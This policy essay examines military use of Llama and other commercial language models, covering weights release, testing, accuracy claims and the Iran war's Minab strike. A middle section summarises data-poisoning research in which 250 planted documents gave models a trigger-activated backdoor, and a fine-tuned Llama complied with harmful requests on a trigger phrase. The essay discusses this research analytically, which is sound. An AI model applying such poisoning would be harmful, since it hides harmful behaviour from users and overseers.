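David Evan Harris, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, objects to Meta's release of Llama's weights rather than to the Pentagon's use of them. According to Decrypt LOL's summary, Harris compares releasing Llama for free to giving advanced military technology to America's opponents, and calls for stronger regulation. Restricting the publication of weights would be the obvious remedy.

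The Jamestown Foundation, which studies China's military, says ChatBIT exposed gaps in the enforcement of licence terms. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that little regulation covers the military use of open models. The Foundation for American Innovation agrees with Harris about future models, saying that releasing one with serious military capabilities would be "a grave mistake" and would let China catch up overnight.

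Zuckerberg had answered this objection in July 2024. In an essay quoted by Gizmodo, he argued that closing the models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive, and would only put America and its allies at a disadvantage. The House chairmen's report gives mixed evidence on this. According to the report, Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of closed American models and copy their abilities, so keeping the weights secret was not enough. But the report also found that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's open model for a few thousand dollars, the kind of danger that worries Harris. China now has strong open models of its own, so restricting a model like Llama would deprive its army of very little.

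Khlaaf and Harris both treat commercial models as a national security problem, and neither trusts a company's terms of use to solve it. They disagree about the weights, a debate Khlaaf considers futile. They also seem to disagree about how useful a model is to an army. Harris's comparison is based on Llama being valuable military technology, while Khlaaf thinks it could be a liability to whoever relies on it. Both could be right about different tasks, since someone writing propaganda or looking for software flaws can discard the model's failures and try again, while an army can't undo a mistaken strike.

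### Assaad: unwitting users and fragile software

In *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, Assaad (2024), an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, raises a concern about people who use Meta's apps. Llama powers AI features in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. AI companies often train their models on what users type, and Meta does not disclose its training data. Assaad infers that someone who asks Instagram for a caption may be helping to improve a military tool without knowing it. This is possible, but Assaad documents no case of it.

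Like Khlaaf, Assaad objects to secret training data and to military use of information that people shared for other purposes. But *Mind the Gap* treats the workers who unknowingly shape military AI mainly as a way for an enemy to interfere with it. Assaad thinks people who contribute unknowingly are themselves wronged, even if the model never makes a mistake. Meta could meet Assaad's objection by asking for consent, but that would do little to address Khlaaf's. A military-only model of the kind Khlaaf wants the government to assess could address both.

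Assaad also argues that open source software is fragile because it depends on the public. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some programmers made changes known as "protestware" to open source software, adding anti-war messages and in some cases deleting files on Russian and Belarusian computers.

The protestware example fits Llama poorly. Protestware spreads when users install a new version of a program that volunteers maintain, but a downloaded copy of Llama stays the same until its owner changes it, and the public can't edit Meta's original. The nearest equivalent is data poisoning, which threatens closed models just as much. Assaad makes a stronger point in warning that open access lets an enemy study how a military tool works. Khlaaf similarly argues that an enemy could practise attacks on the commercial model that a military tool is built on.

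## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

### Does an isolated network make Llama secure?

An agency that runs Llama on an isolated network prevents outsiders from querying the model and companies from altering its copy. In 2025, Khlaaf used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, as an example of the danger of a company altering a model. After Grok praised Hitler, she blamed a change that xAI had made to its standing instructions. In her comments, published on the AI Now Institute's site, she said that this kind of influence gives AI companies and adversaries "far too much control over our military systems".

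Isolating a model doesn't protect against tampering before the download, which now looks easier than it did when *Mind the Gap* came out. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to give each one a backdoor that made it write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

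The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small version of Llama, on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The model learned to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger phrase. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A careless or hostile contractor could therefore bring a backdoor into an isolated network along with the fine-tuned model.

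When Khlaaf told PBS that about 250 documents can change a model's behaviour, she described this result a little too broadly. Users would soon notice gibberish, and nobody in the study trained a model to make subtle mistakes about targets. The largest Llama models have many times more than 13 billion parameters. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. An agency that holds Llama's weights could try the same remedy. There is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned Llama.

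The benefit of isolation also depends on what text the model processes. An enemy can't type a trigger phrase into an isolated system, but could put one in a radio message or social media post that an intelligence tool later processes. A maintenance assistant that uses only the Air Force's own manuals is much less exposed.

Meta could resolve part of this dispute by letting military inspectors examine Llama's training data. Researchers could also test larger models with less obvious backdoors and see whether ordinary military fine-tuning removes them.

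### Defense Llama's advertisement

Little public evidence shows how reliable Llama is in military work, and the best-known example comes from an advertisement. Scale AI said that training Defense Llama on military doctrine and humanitarian law enabled it to give "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses". On the product's website, an imaginary user asked which guided bombs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. The chatbot recommended three, weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds.

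Munitions experts told The Intercept that the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found factual errors in it and said the US arsenal has no 500-pound bunker-busting bomb. Ball also criticised the question, which gave no details of the building beyond its concrete and ruled out the weapons that forces generally use to limit civilian harm. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, the director of Armament Research Services, thought the answer would be more dangerous if a non-specialist used it, because they would be less likely to question it.

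Scale AI's spokesperson, Heather Horniak, said the image illustrated only that a customised model can respond to military questions. Horniak called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the output of the deployed system. The company then added the caption "for demo purposes only".

Horniak has a point, because an advertisement contains a single answer, which a marketing team may have written or shortened, and can't show how often the real tool is wrong. The real tool may have access to weapons manuals, or may prompt the user for more information before it answers. But if the advertisement isn't evidence of how the product performs, the public has only Scale AI's word that it is accurate. The company also used the same scenario in a private demonstration for DefenseScoop, which reported a longer answer that mentioned several factors to consider.

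A blind test would be much better evidence. Officers who choose weapons for a living could grade answers from Defense Llama and from their colleagues without knowing which were which.

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, told The Intercept that no US unit was using such a model to choose weapons, and that anyone who suggested it would be "laughed out of the room". Fifteen months later, a language model was reportedly helping US forces select targets in Iran, which is a different task from choosing weapons but no less serious.

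### Where the 50% figure comes from

Khlaaf's accuracy figure has varied. In a comment that Hendrix and colleagues published on 5 March 2026, she wrote that generative AI fabricates outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", without saying which test she meant. Two weeks later she told PBS that the accuracy of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, was as low as 30% in some situations, and that the average for "these models" was as low as 50%. In August, while presenting the AI Now Institute's work, she told Democracy Now! that the range was 30 to 60%.

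That range closely matches published figures for Maven. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are for image recognition, so they don't show how often Claude or Llama would make a mistake in an intelligence summary. Khlaaf may have based the 50% on a separate test of language models, but even then she seems to have combined two technologies in one range.

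The Maven figures are still poor. The software did much worse than people, which supports Khlaaf, although she rejects that comparison in principle. Her comparison with a coin flip is less fair, because a coin is right half the time only when there are two possible answers. Software that correctly identifies objects half the time, when there are dozens of types to choose from, is far better than chance, though still not good enough to aim a missile.

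A single accuracy rate also doesn't show whether users can tell which answers to doubt. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a test of factual questions that can also measure calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model should be right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. A model that was right half the time could be of some use to an analyst if it reliably marked its guesses.

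### New problems and ordinary work

In April 2025 Khlaaf and West wrote that the neural networks behind foundation models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", meaning tasks unlike those in their training data. They doubted that such models could handle unexpected situations in war. By March 2026 Khlaaf had softened "cannot" to "unlikely".

Results from later in 2026 make even the softer claim hard to defend. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

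Models also made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that humans could solve all of the test's environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The same model can perform very differently in different software, so a military buyer should test the whole product that soldiers will use.

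The models did less well at ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The tasks weren't military, but intelligence analysts also have to pick out what matters from a lot of material.

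The results are compatible because a model can be highly capable without being dependable. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten. If its attempts are independent, 50 attempts will produce at least one correct solution 99.5% of the time, and someone who can check each answer can find it. Mathematicians can use a computer to check a formal proof, so one success is enough. A targeting officer usually has no such check and may have to act on the first answer. Even if a system were right about 99% of its targets, a list of 1,000 would contain about ten mistakes.

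Khlaaf therefore appears to have underestimated what these models can do, but she has good reason to doubt that an army can depend on them. None of the 2026 results are for Llama. Testers could settle the matter for Llama by trying a particular Llama-based tool at a particular military job, with incomplete information and an enemy trying to deceive it. They would have to set the acceptable error rate in advance.

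### Testing before use

The US military has long had procedures for this kind of testing. Khlaaf and West describe two parts: verification, which checks that a system meets its specifications, and validation, which checks that it does its intended job in real conditions without unacceptable risk. Field tests can include war games, simulations and live exercises. Khlaaf and West complain that Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI, looked at models' general capabilities instead. Its successor promised "rapid user-centric experimentation" but gave few details of how it would test systems.

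In 2025 the Pentagon halved the office of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. That year the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts to the frontier model developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the cut "speaks for itself", and that proper testing usually takes much longer than the timescale of these contracts. Judging from public evaluation results, she thought the four companies' models would probably fall short of normal defence standards for critical uses. She accepted that purely experimental projects might not need such tests, but pointed out that the Pentagon had announced these contracts as a way to address "critical national security challenges".

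This is reasonable evidence that the Pentagon was putting speed ahead of testing, but it doesn't show that any particular model failed. The Pentagon may hold classified test results, and a smaller office could still examine the most dangerous systems carefully. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says many claims about how well military AI works remain untested. The Pentagon could answer much of this criticism by giving independent auditors the error rates it requires and its test results for each use.

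Outside laboratories can run their own tests on Llama, but not on Defense Llama.

### The Iran war and human review

Human review came under much greater pressure when the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in 38 days.

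The war is relevant to Khlaaf's wider argument about commercial models, but it is not direct evidence about Llama, because Maven reportedly ran Claude, a closed model. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding.

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other counts are higher. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

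People familiar with US targeting disagree about AI's role. Former military leaders quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* thought the target was a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a US list for years. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and human reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the day or two before the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but whose note others missed, partly because the military's computer systems did not share information.

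Officials involved in the Pentagon's review described to Bloomberg a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on Palantir's technology, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

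These accounts could all be partly true. Old intelligence may have put the school on the list before any language model was involved, and officers may then have trusted the software too much to check again. If so, a model could have passed on the mistake without fabricating anything. Minab is therefore weak evidence for Khlaaf's claims about fabricated outputs, but stronger evidence for her doubts about human review, since several layers of people apparently failed to notice a school.

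People have made similar mistakes without language models. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with US strikes in Afghanistan that hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed ten civilians in 2021. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what the military already does.

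Some retired commanders still see a clear difference between AI that supports a decision and AI that makes it. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that this is the "critical distinction", whereas Khlaaf considers it superficial in practice. The public evidence from Iran can't settle the argument. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the defence think tank RUSI, says that the degree of human oversight there remains unclear. Useful evidence would include how long reviewers spent on each target, how often they rejected the software's recommendations, and how many errors they missed.

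*Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, which the AI Now Institute and Airwars published in July 2026, covers both language models and older image-recognition systems. When Khlaaf discussed it on Democracy Now!, she said the cause of the Minab strike was still unclear, and she did not present the paper as an explanation.

The US military may not have the records to determine which strikes involved AI. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in a US air strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official had said that image-recognition software helped identify targets for that night's strikes. A military spokesperson first told Airwars there was no indication that AI had played any part in the strike that killed al-Rawi, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether it was among those the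 official meant. Khlaaf told PBS that it would be trivial for engineers to record whether a recommendation came from AI. Such records would show investigators which strikes to examine, though not why a model made a particular recommendation.
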